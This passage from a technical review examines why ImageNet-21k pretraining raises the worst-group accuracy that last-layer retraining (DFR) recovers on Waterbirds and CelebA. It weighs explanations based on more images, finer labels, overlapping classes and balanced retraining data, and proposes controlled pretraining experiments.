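These photographs can't explain an advantage of ImageNet-21k over ImageNet-1k, because both sets contain them. Only ImageNet-21k's 13 million additional images could produce a difference. Those images may well include more of CUB's photographs, since ImageNet and CUB both drew on Flickr, but the published counts cover only ImageNet-1k. Checksums also miss resized or recompressed copies.

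### Familiar classes and a refitted last layer

Matching classes could help DFR in particular because it has so few images to learn from. Sariyildiz and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They took 5,000 ImageNet-21k classes that are not in ImageNet-1k and sorted them into five levels of 1,000, from the most to the least similar to the ImageNet-1k classes. They measured similarity in WordNet, with a formula known as Lin similarity:

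$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2 \log p(a)}{\log p(c_1) + \log p(c_2)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of encountering concept $c$ or one of its descendants, and $a$ is the most specific ancestor that the two concepts share. Two species of gull share a rare ancestor, so their similarity is close to 1. If two concepts share only the root of the tree, which has probability 1, their similarity is 0.

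They then froze networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fitted a linear classifier for each level. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for two ResNet-50s, one pretrained with labels and one without (DINO).

| Classes to recognise | Labels, 2 images per class | DINO, 2 images per class | Labels, all images | DINO, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 56.6% | 32.2% | 75.8% | 74.8% |
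| Level 1 (most similar) | 34.4% | 27.9% | 67.9% | 71.1% |
| Level 2 | 26.2% | 22.6% | 63.1% | 67.2% |
| Level 3 | 23.9% | 21.9% | 59.0% | 63.2% |

Accuracy falls as the classes become less familiar. The pretraining labels don't explain all of the decline, because accuracy also falls for the DINO network, which was trained without labels. With all the images, accuracy drops from ImageNet-1k to level 3 by 16.8 points for the network trained with labels and by 11.6 points for DINO. The difference of about five points is a rough estimate of what matching labels contribute.

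With two images per class, the same calculation gives 22 points. Most of this benefit disappears when the classes are related but not identical to the pretraining classes. On level 1, the network trained with labels leads DINO by only 6.5 points, down from 24.4.

DFR on Waterbirds uses fewer than three images per species, so it is closer to the two-image case. Many of those species are only related to a class in ImageNet-1k but are classes themselves in ImageNet-21k, and the table shows the largest difference for that change.

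Two things weaken the comparison. DFR separates two broad groups of birds rather than 1,000 classes, so it can succeed without telling most species apart. In the first row, the linear classifier trains on images that the labeled network had already learned to classify, which probably exaggerates that network's lead.

### How background classes could help

Background features can help a network classify birds, because the last layer can use a clear background feature to correct a bird feature that the background has distorted.

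Let the bird's class be $c$ and the background $s$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose the backbone has only one useful feature, which responds to the bird but also partly to the background:

$$r = c + 0.5s + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a waterbird on land, $c = +1$ and $s = -1$, so $r$ is 0.5 on average, one standard deviation above the decision threshold of zero. The classifier gets 84% of this group right. For a waterbird on water, $r$ averages 1.5 and the classifier is almost always right. Balanced data cannot improve the worst group, because the last layer has nothing to adjust except the threshold, and moving it to help one rare group would hurt the other.

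Now suppose the backbone also has a separate feature equal to $s$. The last layer can subtract half of it:

$$r - 0.5s = c + \varepsilon$$

Every group is now two standard deviations from the threshold, and worst-group accuracy rises to 98%. The best weight on the background feature is negative here, not zero.

Scenery classes could encourage a network to represent an object separately from its background. Sariyildiz and colleagues describe a classifier, trained on the most distant ImageNet-21k classes, that confidently labeled an ImageNet-1k photograph of a ptarmigan, a mountain grouse, as "peak" and labeled a photograph of a dalmatian as "snow". A network that has to learn "ptarmigan" and "peak" as separate classes can't treat a mountain as a sure sign of either, so it has more reason to represent the bird and the mountain separately.

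This may not add much on Waterbirds, because the features of a fine-tuned ImageNet-1k ResNet-50 already separate land from water with 91.4% worst-group accuracy. If the background feature in the example is right only 91.4% of the time, subtracting half of it still gives about 95%, and a perfect background feature would add just three more points. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that a background feature ImageNet-1k already provides can give most of the benefit.

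A stronger background feature also doesn't guarantee better bird features. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle in each training image. Birds take up little of the picture, so a rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background. Recovered WGA fell, while accuracy at telling land from water was 91.8%, the highest of the five augmentation settings, although its lead over training without augmentation was within the variation between runs.

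### When a clear background feature does harm

The correction works because the retraining data are balanced. With skewed data, the last layer has a reason to add the background feature instead of subtracting it. If the background matches the label with probability $p$, logistic regression with plenty of data learns to decide by the sign of

$$r - 0.5s + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) s$$

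where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, 0.5 in the example. The first two terms remove the distortion, and the third puts some reliance on the background back. The noisier the bird feature and the stronger the correlation, the larger the third term becomes.

| Data for refitting the last layer | WGA, mixed feature only | WGA, mixed feature and background |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 98% |
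| Background matches 95% of the time | 84% | 90% |
| Background matches 99% of the time | 84% | 80% |

At the 95% correlation of the Waterbirds training set, the background feature still helps in this example, but it loses more than half of its benefit. It does harm at 99%, and also at 95% if the bird feature was already clean. A feature equal to $c + \varepsilon$ alone would score 98%, and adding a background feature to it would lower the score to 90%.

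Real backbones show the same danger. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan and colleagues froze three backbones, tried to remove the background information from their features, and then fitted linear classifiers to the skewed Waterbirds training set. The backbones were a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a RegNetY pretrained on SWAG and then ImageNet, and DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels.

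They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each picture, then measured how strongly each feature depended on the pixels inside and outside the outline. A feature's score was its average dependence on bird pixels minus its average dependence on background pixels. They kept only the features with the highest scores.

For a second method, they trained a linear autoencoder, a network that re-encodes the features and then reconstructs the originals. It divided the encoding into one part that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background and a remainder. A penalty discouraged the bird and background parts from carrying the same information. The results for the ResNet-50 were:

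| Features given to the classifier | WGA |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 60.2% |
| The 100 that depend most on the bird | 67.7% |
| The top 300 after a random rotation of the feature space | 55.8% |
| The autoencoder's bird part | 78.7% |
| 20 principal components of the bird part | 81.7% |
| All 2,048, with the classifier trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

The first and last rows use the same features and differ by 23 points. The ResNet-50 features represented the birds well enough, but a classifier fitted to skewed data wrongly relied on the background information in those features. Selecting the right features recovered some of the loss, and the autoencoder recovered nearly all of it.

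The rotation, which mixes every feature with all the others, made the selection useless. This suggests that some of the original features respond mainly to the bird and others mainly to the background. But since the autoencoder did much better than selection, many features must respond to both, like $r$ in the example. The division also depends on the backbone. Keeping the most bird-focused features also helped for RegNetY, but it lowered accuracy for DINOv2.

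The autoencoder still relied on balanced data. Darbinyan and colleagues trained it after repeating images from the rare groups until all four groups were the same size, which required a group label for every training image. They also treat 82.9% as an upper limit for linear classifiers on these features, but that figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points over five fits. They fitted these classifiers without a penalty on the weights, whereas DFR, which uses an L1 penalty, gets 88% from a frozen ResNet-50.

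None of the three backbones had supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k, so the experiment doesn't show whether that dataset's scenery classes make backgrounds easier to misuse. It also doesn't test whether background features can help. If the correction in the example matters in practice, removing those features before a balanced refit should lower worst-group accuracy.

### Benchmarks with less overlap

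If matching classes explain the gain, the gain should be smaller where few classes match. CelebA is an imperfect test because the older ImageNet-21k contains over a million photographs of people. The frozen networks show a larger gap on CelebA than on Waterbirds, 15 points compared with 6. But the ResNet-50 also had more errors to correct on CelebA, and the ConvNeXt networks removed about half of the worst-group errors on both benchmarks.

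The results after fine-tuning seem to give more support to the view that the gain comes from classes that match the benchmark. The same ConvNeXt-Large checkpoint, pretrained on both label sets, made 69% fewer errors than the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds' worst group, but only 26% fewer on CelebA's. However, the CelebA figure depends on very few test photographs, and fine-tuning on CelebA's many portraits may have made up for the lack of matching classes in pretraining.

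Satellite images provide a better test. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a network can't simply transfer its ImageNet features to WILDS-FMOW. Both datasets include barns, dams, lighthouses and prisons, but a lighthouse photographed from the ground looks little like one seen from above. If matching classes were the only source of the gain, ImageNet-21k should hardly help here, but ConvNeXt-Small recovered nine points more than the ResNet-50.

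This result is not strong evidence against the overlap view, because the two networks also differ in architecture and training recipe. But it does show that a gap this large can arise without pretraining on photographs of the test classes, so some of ConvNeXt's lead on Waterbirds may also be unrelated to bird classes.

With the architecture held fixed, Yang and colleagues found that ImageNet-21k pretraining raised the worst-group accuracy ViT-Base recovered on Waterbirds but not on the CheXpert X-rays. This is what we would expect if the gain came from classes that match the benchmark, but features learned from more images or finer labels might also fail to help on X-rays. The ResNet-50 results count against the matching-class explanation, because that model gained nothing on Waterbirds from the same additional bird classes.

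### Removing the matching classes

A more decisive experiment would remove the bird classes from ImageNet-21k, pretrain a network on the rest and retrain its last layer on Waterbirds. A control network would be pretrained with equally many classes and images of unrelated subjects, such as tools or vehicles, removed instead. If only the first network lost accuracy, the subject of the classes would matter, not just their number.

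The 2021 release of ImageNet-21k filtered the people categories in the 2011 release, so comparing the two allows a similar test. Sariyildiz and colleagues checked the 5,000 classes in their benchmark and found the same images in both releases, so the bird and scenery classes among them are unchanged. If people categories matter for CelebA, a network pretrained on the 2011 release should recover more worst-group accuracy on CelebA than one pretrained on the 2021 release, but the two should perform about equally well on Waterbirds.

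Pretraining without labels removes the class names but keeps the photographs. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet-1k images, either with labels or with one of three label-free methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). The networks pretrained with labels recovered the most worst-group accuracy on all four image benchmarks, but the others came close. Yang and colleagues' DINO network did slightly better on Waterbirds than their ViT-Base pretrained with ImageNet-21k labels. A network evidently doesn't need a label for each species, but it may need photographs of birds, which all of these networks had in their pretraining data.

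Earlier experiments that varied the subject of the pretraining classes had different results. Ramanujan and colleagues found that the subject made little difference to their results on wildlife photographs, while Huh and colleagues' AlexNet recognised living things better after pretraining on living things alone. The AlexNet experiment is closer to DFR because it left the backbone unchanged. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, so it could learn about animals then even if its pretraining had not included them.

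## Whether the features or the balanced retraining data do the work

The explanations based on images, finer labels and matching classes all depend on ImageNet-21k giving a network better features. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps a network handle images unlike any in its training set, but that even very large pretraining does little to correct a bias in the task's own data. Correcting that bias, they argue, takes a separate step, such as DFR. If they are right, much of a high recovered WGA comes from the few hundred balanced images rather than from the backbone.

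### The argument from logistic regression

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a simple version of this claim. Let $x_i$ be the features of a training example and $y_i$ its label, coded as $+1$ or $-1$. Pretraining supplies the starting weights $w_0$, and gradient descent then reduces the logistic loss $L$ that DFR also uses, here without a penalty. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_i \frac{y_i}{1 + e^{\,y_i\, w \cdot x_i}}\, x_i$$

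This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every step stays within the space $W$ that those inputs span. Training therefore never changes the part of $w_0$ that is perpendicular to $W$. Inside $W$, the loss has a single minimum $w^*$, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The final weights are

$$\hat{w} = w^* + (\text{the part of } w_0 \text{ perpendicular to } W)$$

Suppose the three features are the bird, the background and whether it is night, and every training photograph shows daytime, so the third feature is always zero. Training then determines the weights on the bird and the background, including any excess weight on the background, regardless of pretraining. The night feature keeps its weight from pretraining, which matters only for photographs taken at night. The Waterbirds training set includes waterbirds on land, so by this argument pretraining should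 not help with them.

But the theorem holds for fixed features. Replacing an ImageNet-1k backbone with an ImageNet-21k one changes the features $x$, and so changes $W$ and $w^*$. When the backbone is frozen, pretraining can affect DFR's results only through these features, because DFR discards the old last layer.

The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum. The loss has none if a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, and networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds often classify every training image correctly. The weights then keep growing, and their direction when training stops can still depend on their initial values.

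### Shifts inside and outside the training data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real networks by altering ImageNet in four ways. Two of the alterations changed only how often each kind of image appeared in the test set compared with the training set, and the other two added kinds of test images that were absent from training.

| Change | Training images | Test images | Benefit of pretraining |
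|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | Random colour | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are a quarter as common as the rest | Frequencies reversed | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random colour | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The study compared two pretrained vision transformers (CLIP and one from Steiner and colleagues) with a transformer of the same size trained from scratch. The last column gives effective robustness relative to the transformer trained from scratch.

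They also compared 55 pretrained networks with 78 trained from scratch on existing variants of ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected to resemble the original, no pretrained network had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings, some pretrained networks had much more.

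Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to judge which images could have come from ImageNet, so that they could separate the two kinds of shift within each variant. Pretraining helped little with the drawings, paintings and cartoons that passed as ImageNet images, and much more with those that did not. This evidence is limited because only 162 of the 50,889 sketches passed. On ImageNet-V2, pretraining hardly helped even with the 8,080 images that did not pass. They suggest that those images are harder but not really different in kind.

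*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that allow a similar comparison for the two label sets. Both networks are ViT-Base models trained with Steiner and colleagues' augmentation recipe, and the ImageNet-21k network had a final training stage on ImageNet-1k.

| Test set | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | Gain |
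|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.2% | 84.5% | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.4% | 74.0% | 7.6 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 28.0% | 43.2% | 15.2 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 38.0% | 56.8% | 18.8 |

The gains are much larger on drawings and renditions than on new photographs, which matches Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule. But low starting accuracy also leaves more room for improvement, and these are raw gains rather than gains in effective robustness.

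Hwang and colleagues mainly studied what happens to this robustness when such networks are fine-tuned further on one ImageNet variant and tested on the others. Networks pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion image-text pairs, lost so much accuracy on the other variants that they did worse than networks pretrained on far smaller sets. The supervised networks they tested did not have such a large drop, so the result is not evidence against ImageNet-21k. It also concerns changes of style and viewpoint, not groups within a biased dataset.

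### How far the rule fits the Waterbirds gains

The rule, taken strictly, conflicts with the base worst-group accuracy results on Waterbirds. The rare combinations are present in the training set, yet the ImageNet-21k network did better in all fifteen pairs that Ghosal and Li compared.

But Cohen-Wang and colleagues found an exception that may apply here. Pretraining did provide some effective robustness when they gave 90% of the training images their class colour instead of half. They argue that counterexamples had become so scarce that the shift was almost outside the training data, and that a pretrained network generalizes better from the few that remain. Ghosal and colleagues had explained their Waterbirds results in much the same way.

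Waterbirds is even more extreme, since only 56 of its 1,113 training waterbirds (5%) are on land. Men make up a similar share of the blond people in CelebA (5.7%), but there are 1,387 blond men. On CelebA, a fine-tuned CLIP network had very little effective robustness compared with networks trained from scratch. The number of counterexamples may therefore matter more than their share, which would also help explain why larger pretraining raises base worst-group accuracy so much on Waterbirds in particular.

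The measures also differ, since effective robustness excludes any rise in worst-group accuracy that merely accompanies higher ordinary accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretrained networks with ones that had no pretraining, whereas both networks in each of Ghosal and Li's pairs were pretrained.

### Pretraining together with a bias correction

If pretraining and bias correction solve different problems, they should work best together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on WILDS-FMOW, where the training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. They used a pretrained CLIP ResNet-50 and a form of DFR that weights the regions equally instead of drawing equal samples from them. Pretraining and DFR each improved effective robustness in worst-region accuracy, and combining them improved it most.

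They then looked at which test images each step corrected, averaging over 64 runs. The images corrected by pretraining hardly overlapped with those corrected by DFR, and combining the two methods corrected most of the images in each set. This is good evidence that DFR does more than repeat the effect of pretraining. The evidence that pretraining handles the later years and DFR handles the regional imbalance is weaker, because the DFR refit also used images from later years.

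A second test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a class-specific tint added to 80% of the training images and black borders added to the test images. Every test image posed both problems, and the corrections overlapped more than in the first test. Pretraining combined with randomly tinted training images gave the highest accuracy on the altered test set, but not the highest effective robustness.

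Their CelebA experiment shows most clearly how the features and the balanced data depend on each other. They took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the other hair colour, keeping only the changes to the hair. Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, while fine-tuning it on all of CelebA gave hardly any effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust for their accuracy, but much less accurate, even with many more images.

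Unbiased data removed most of the reliance on gender, and pretraining made a dataset of only 64 examples sufficient. DFR is a similar case. The figure of 64 is somewhat optimistic, though, because the training settings were chosen by averaging results over 32 different sets of that size.

### Why retraining the last layer works

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues examined the role of balanced retraining data in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training set. This suggested that retraining had some benefit that didn't depend on balanced data.

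Their first hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which the features of all images in a class can shrink towards the class mean late in training. The mean for waterbirds would lie close to the waterbirds on water, because there are so many of them, and this would bias the boundary between the two class means. The features of held-out images do not collapse, so gradient descent could find a better boundary for them, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

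Neither part held up. They measured collapse as

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\, \Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, the two matrices hold the variation within classes and between class means, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. The value should approach zero, but it did not do so even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained last layer was also still some way from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. Nor did a group's margin on the held-out images predict its test accuracy well. The correlations were below 0.3 on Waterbirds and around 0.5 on CelebA.

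Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority-group to majority-group size from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training data and the held-out retraining data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly improved on ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. The same pattern appeared with a ResNet-50 and a small Swin transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

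They could also explain the earlier successes without group labels. On Waterbirds, the earlier experiments drew the held-out data from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Another method weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the original network gave to the correct class and $\gamma$ is a setting. Images the network got wrong receive more weight, and many of them belong to rare groups.

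These results indicate that balance is the main reason retraining helps a given network, but the backbone can still matter. Hill and colleagues report the correlation between WGA before and after retraining for each level of balance in the held-out data. With fully balanced groups, it is 0.90 on Waterbirds and 0.83 on CelebA. Networks whose original training data was better balanced therefore tended to do better after retraining too, even though the held-out balance was the same. The correlations rest on only five levels of balance and do not show how large the differences were, but they suggest that skewed fine-tuning can also affect the features themselves.

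### Class balance and the benefit of larger models

The balance of the task data can also determine whether a better backbone helps. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, with and without balancing the two classes. They did not balance the groups or refit the last layer separately.

Larger networks had higher WGA on Waterbirds and CelebA when the classes were balanced with a suitable method. Among networks that fit all their training data, the gain was up to 12 points. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, size made little difference or lowered WGA. Researchers who used only skewed data could easily have concluded that larger networks are no more robust.

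The best way to balance the classes depends on the dataset. Discarding images from the larger class worked best on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds. Cutting the 3,682 training landbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Repeating images from the smaller class avoids that loss, but on CelebA it made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, probably because the network memorized the images of blond men.

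The best class-balancing methods reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 74.1% on CelebA with ConvNeXt-V2 Base, well below the 92.9% and 88.3% that DFR recovers from a ResNet-50. Balancing classes evidently doesn't fully replace balancing groups. But the experiment also shows that the same improvement in the backbone can appear as a large gain, a small gain or a loss in base WGA, depending on the fine-tuning data. This makes it hard to attribute a gain in base WGA to pretraining alone. The ImageNet-21k comparisons of base WGA all used skewed data.

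### What a balanced refit leaves behind

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found signs that DFR only partly removes the effect of the spurious attribute, so recovered WGA may not reflect the core feature alone. Besides Waterbirds, they used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, which a network has to classify as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch attached to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, they digitally added patches to 60 validation and 479 test images of malignant lesions.

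| Group | Accuracy before refit | Accuracy after refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Le and colleagues track the group that was worst before the refit, and they report that group's accuracy rising from 64.4% to 85.8% on the skin images. WGA as usually defined is 77.7% after the refit, because a different group is then the worst. The worst group also changes on Waterbirds, from waterbirds on land to the larger group of landbirds on water.

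The refit set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues then used heat maps to see which parts of an image each surviving feature responded to. The refit dropped features that responded only to patches and kept some that responded only to the lesion. But it also kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one.

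A classifier can give a mixed feature a nonzero weight without still relying on patches, because other features can cancel the unwanted part. Le and colleagues also warn that such heat maps may be inaccurate and that results on these skin images may not apply elsewhere.

Malignant lesions with patches are the refit network's strongest group, though they should be its weakest if the network still associated patches with benign lesions. This may be because digitally added patches occur only on malignant lesions and photographed patches only on benign ones, so the last layer could have learned to tell the two kinds apart. In that case, the held-out data still contained a spurious correlation despite their balanced group counts, and the accuracies after the refit partly reflect it.

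### Features from earlier layers

A network may also have useful information that never reaches the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) uses features from every layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The method first fits a linear classifier to all of these features on balanced data, with a penalty that favours using few of them. It then fits a new last layer to the highest-scoring features.

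| Dataset | WGA, last layer only | WGA, all layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 | +2.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 | +2.4 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 | −1.9 |

The gain on HAM10000 is smaller than the spread of the ordinary DFR runs. The CelebA gain is clearer across the five runs, but it amounts to only about five more photographs of blond men classified correctly. The CelebA comparison also uses a rather low DFR result, since Kirichenko and colleagues had already reached 88.3% from the last layer alone, and the all-layer method had more settings to tune. Accuracy on Waterbirds falls by several times the spread between runs, although Hameed and colleagues describe the results as very close.

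These small changes still show why recovered WGA measures only the information that a linear classifier can easily use at the last layer, rather than all the information in the network. Each layer is computed from earlier ones, so later layers cannot add information about the image. They make some of the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use and discard the rest. The Waterbirds result suggests that giving the classifier more features can even lower recovered WGA when there are so few images to fit it on.

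An ImageNet-1k network with a lower recovered WGA than its ImageNet-21k counterpart may therefore still represent the birds well in an earlier layer, even if training on coarser labels did little to preserve that detail in its final features. Refitting both networks on features from all layers would test this. If the gap closed, both networks would have the information, and the larger label set would only have changed which layers it is available in.

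### The same balanced data with different backbones

When two backbones receive the same balanced retraining data, that data cannot explain why they differ in recovered worst-group accuracy. The largest such difference is 39 points on Waterbirds, between Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50s that started from ImageNet-1k weights and those that started from random weights.

Between the two ImageNets the gap is much smaller. Yang and colleagues' ViT-Base pair, with groups known, allows a comparison of what each change adds on Waterbirds:

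| WGA | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain from ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refit | 51.2% | 69.9% | 18.7 |
| After balanced refit | 80.4% | 87.2% | 6.8 |
| Gain from refit | 29.2 | 17.3 | |

Together, the last-layer refit and the larger pretraining add 36 points of worst-group accuracy. Starting from the weakest network, the refit adds 29.2 points and the larger pretraining then adds 6.8. In the opposite order, the larger pretraining adds 18.7 and the refit adds 17.3. Each change adds less when it comes second because the two partly fix the same errors, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

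The refit row reflects more than the effect of balance, because DFR also uses new images, rescales the features and penalizes the weights. Balance probably contributes the most, since balancing the backgrounds alone added 23 points to the linear classifiers that Darbinyan and colleagues fitted to a frozen ResNet-50.

Yang and colleagues' two ResNet-50 networks both reached 90.2% after the refit, which added 13.7 points to the ImageNet-1k network and 15.7 to the ImageNet-21k network. This pair therefore leaves no difference between the backbones to explain.

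## Where the explanations predict different results

Published checkpoints differ in too many ways to show why ImageNet-21k pretraining helps. New pretraining runs could show this by changing the number of images, the detail of the labels and the subjects of the classes one at a time. ViT-Base is a good model for these runs because its ImageNet-21k version recovered about seven points more WGA on Waterbirds than its ImageNet-1k version, while the ResNet-50 pair showed no gain. Researchers have already done runs similar to several of these, but they published ordinary accuracy, not recovered WGA.

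### The pretraining runs

Every network should be trained with the same recipe for the same number of steps. Steiner and colleagues matched computation this way, training for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k and 30 on ImageNet-21k. With batches of 4,096 images, 300 epochs of ImageNet-1k take about 94,000 steps, which is enough for 27 epochs of the full ImageNet-21k. That is probably long enough, since Touvron and colleagues report similar results from 30 and 90 epochs on ImageNet-21k.

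| Pretraining set | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | 1,000 |
| Full 21k | 14.2 million | 21,841 |
| Merged 21k | 14.2 million | about 1,000 |
| Small 21k | 1.28 million | 21,841 |
| Small merged 21k | 1.28 million | about 1,000 |
| Full 21k without added birds, scenery or people (three sets) | fewer | fewer |
| Full 21k after a random removal of equal size (three sets) | fewer | fewer |

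Merged 21k replaces each label with a WordNet ancestor. When Hong and colleagues merged classes this way, they had 2,281 classes left after moving two steps up the tree and 519 after four, so three steps should leave about 1,000. Small 21k keeps about 9% of the images in every class.

"Added" classes are those that ImageNet-1k lacks. Removing every bird class, not just the added ones, would leave the network with fewer birds than an ImageNet-1k network has seen. That would test whether birds matter at all, not whether the added ones explain the gain. Each random removal should take out as many classes and images as the targeted removal it is paired with, from subjects other than birds, scenery and people.

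The four 21k sets without removals form a two-by-two factorial design, in which each number of images occurs with each level of label detail. ImageNet-1k can't replace small merged 21k in that design, because its classes cover different subjects and its labels are more consistent. If $R$ is the recovered WGA, the benefit of fine labels is $R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{merged}}$ with many images and $R_{\text{small}} - R_{\text{small merged}}$ with few. The difference between these two benefits is the interaction:

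$$I = (R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{merged}}) - (R_{\text{small}} - R_{\text{small merged}})$$

If $I$ is zero, images and labels contribute independently. If it is positive, fine labels help more when there are more images.

Using one recipe throughout does not make the comparison entirely fair. Steiner and colleagues found that nearly any augmentation or regularization helped on ImageNet-1k but, at equal computation, hurt all but the largest models on ImageNet-21k. The ImageNet-1k and full 21k runs therefore need repeating with a second recipe, one with light augmentation if the first was heavy.

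### What each explanation predicts

The first two rows compare recovered WGA with that of full 21k, and the others compare it with the matching random removal.

| Change | More images | More and finer classes | Matching classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the labels | No change | Lower | Unclear on Waterbirds |
| Keep 1.28 million images | Lower | Little change | Slightly lower |
| Remove added birds | No difference | No difference | Lower on Waterbirds only |
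| Remove added scenery | No difference | No difference | Perhaps lower on Waterbirds only |
| Remove added people | No difference | No difference | Lower on CelebA only |

Merging labels leaves the photographs unchanged, so any change in recovered worst-group accuracy must come from the labels. The matching explanation makes no clear prediction for Waterbirds, because merging removes species names but may leave a class such as "aquatic bird", which is close to the benchmark's own label. A follow-up run could label every bird in the full ImageNet-21k "bird" and keep all other labels the same. If recovered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell, that would show that the bird names matter as well as the photographs.

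**Keeping fewer images.** Small 21k has only about 59 images per class, which might be too few for the network to benefit from fine labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, give a reason to expect this. For $K$ classes with $n$ images each, they derive an upper bound on a later task's error, which has the form

$$a + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{Kn}}$$

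where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$ do not depend on $K$ or $n$. With the total $Kn$ fixed, the last term is constant, and the bound is lowest when $K/n = (c/b)^2$. The best ratio of classes to images per class therefore depends on the task but not on the size of the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18s on up to 100,000 ImageNet images and found that, with frozen backbones, an intermediate number of classes did best on their six test tasks. The ratio of classes to images per class is 0.8 for ImageNet-1k, 34 for full 21k and 372 for small 21k. Small 21k could therefore do badly because it has too few images per class, even if finer classes help. Comparing it with small merged 21k is safer than comparing it with ImageNet-1k, because the two small 21k sets contain the same photographs.

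Only the matching explanation predicts that removing the bird classes from the pretraining data would lower worst-group accuracy more than a random removal would. Removing those classes should remove most of the relevant photographs, because few ImageNet images show both an animal and an object. Ramanujan and colleagues checked 20,000 validation images with expert-reviewed labels, and only 1.1% had both kinds of label.

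If background features help the last layer correct distorted bird features, removing scenery should make land and water harder to tell apart and so lower the worst-group accuracy that retraining recovers. The effect may be small because ImageNet-1k features already separate them fairly well. Base worst-group accuracy could rise or fall.

If the people classes in ImageNet-21k mainly strengthen gender features, removing them from the pretraining data might lower gender accuracy without lowering the worst-group accuracy recovered on CelebA. This test requires the 2011 release, since the 2021 release already omits most of these classes.

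### Measuring the effect

Each network should go through DFR twice, once with a frozen backbone and once after fine-tuning on the benchmark. Comparing the two results shows how much fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data can narrow the gap between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k pretraining. Every network should get the same number of attempts to find good fine-tuning settings.

All networks should use the same balanced draws from the validation set, the same image size and the same set of penalties to choose from. A second linear classifier should be trained on the same features of the same balanced images to predict the spurious attribute. If removing scenery lowers both background accuracy and recovered WGA, that supports the correction mechanism. If recovered WGA falls while background accuracy stays the same, the loss has some other cause.

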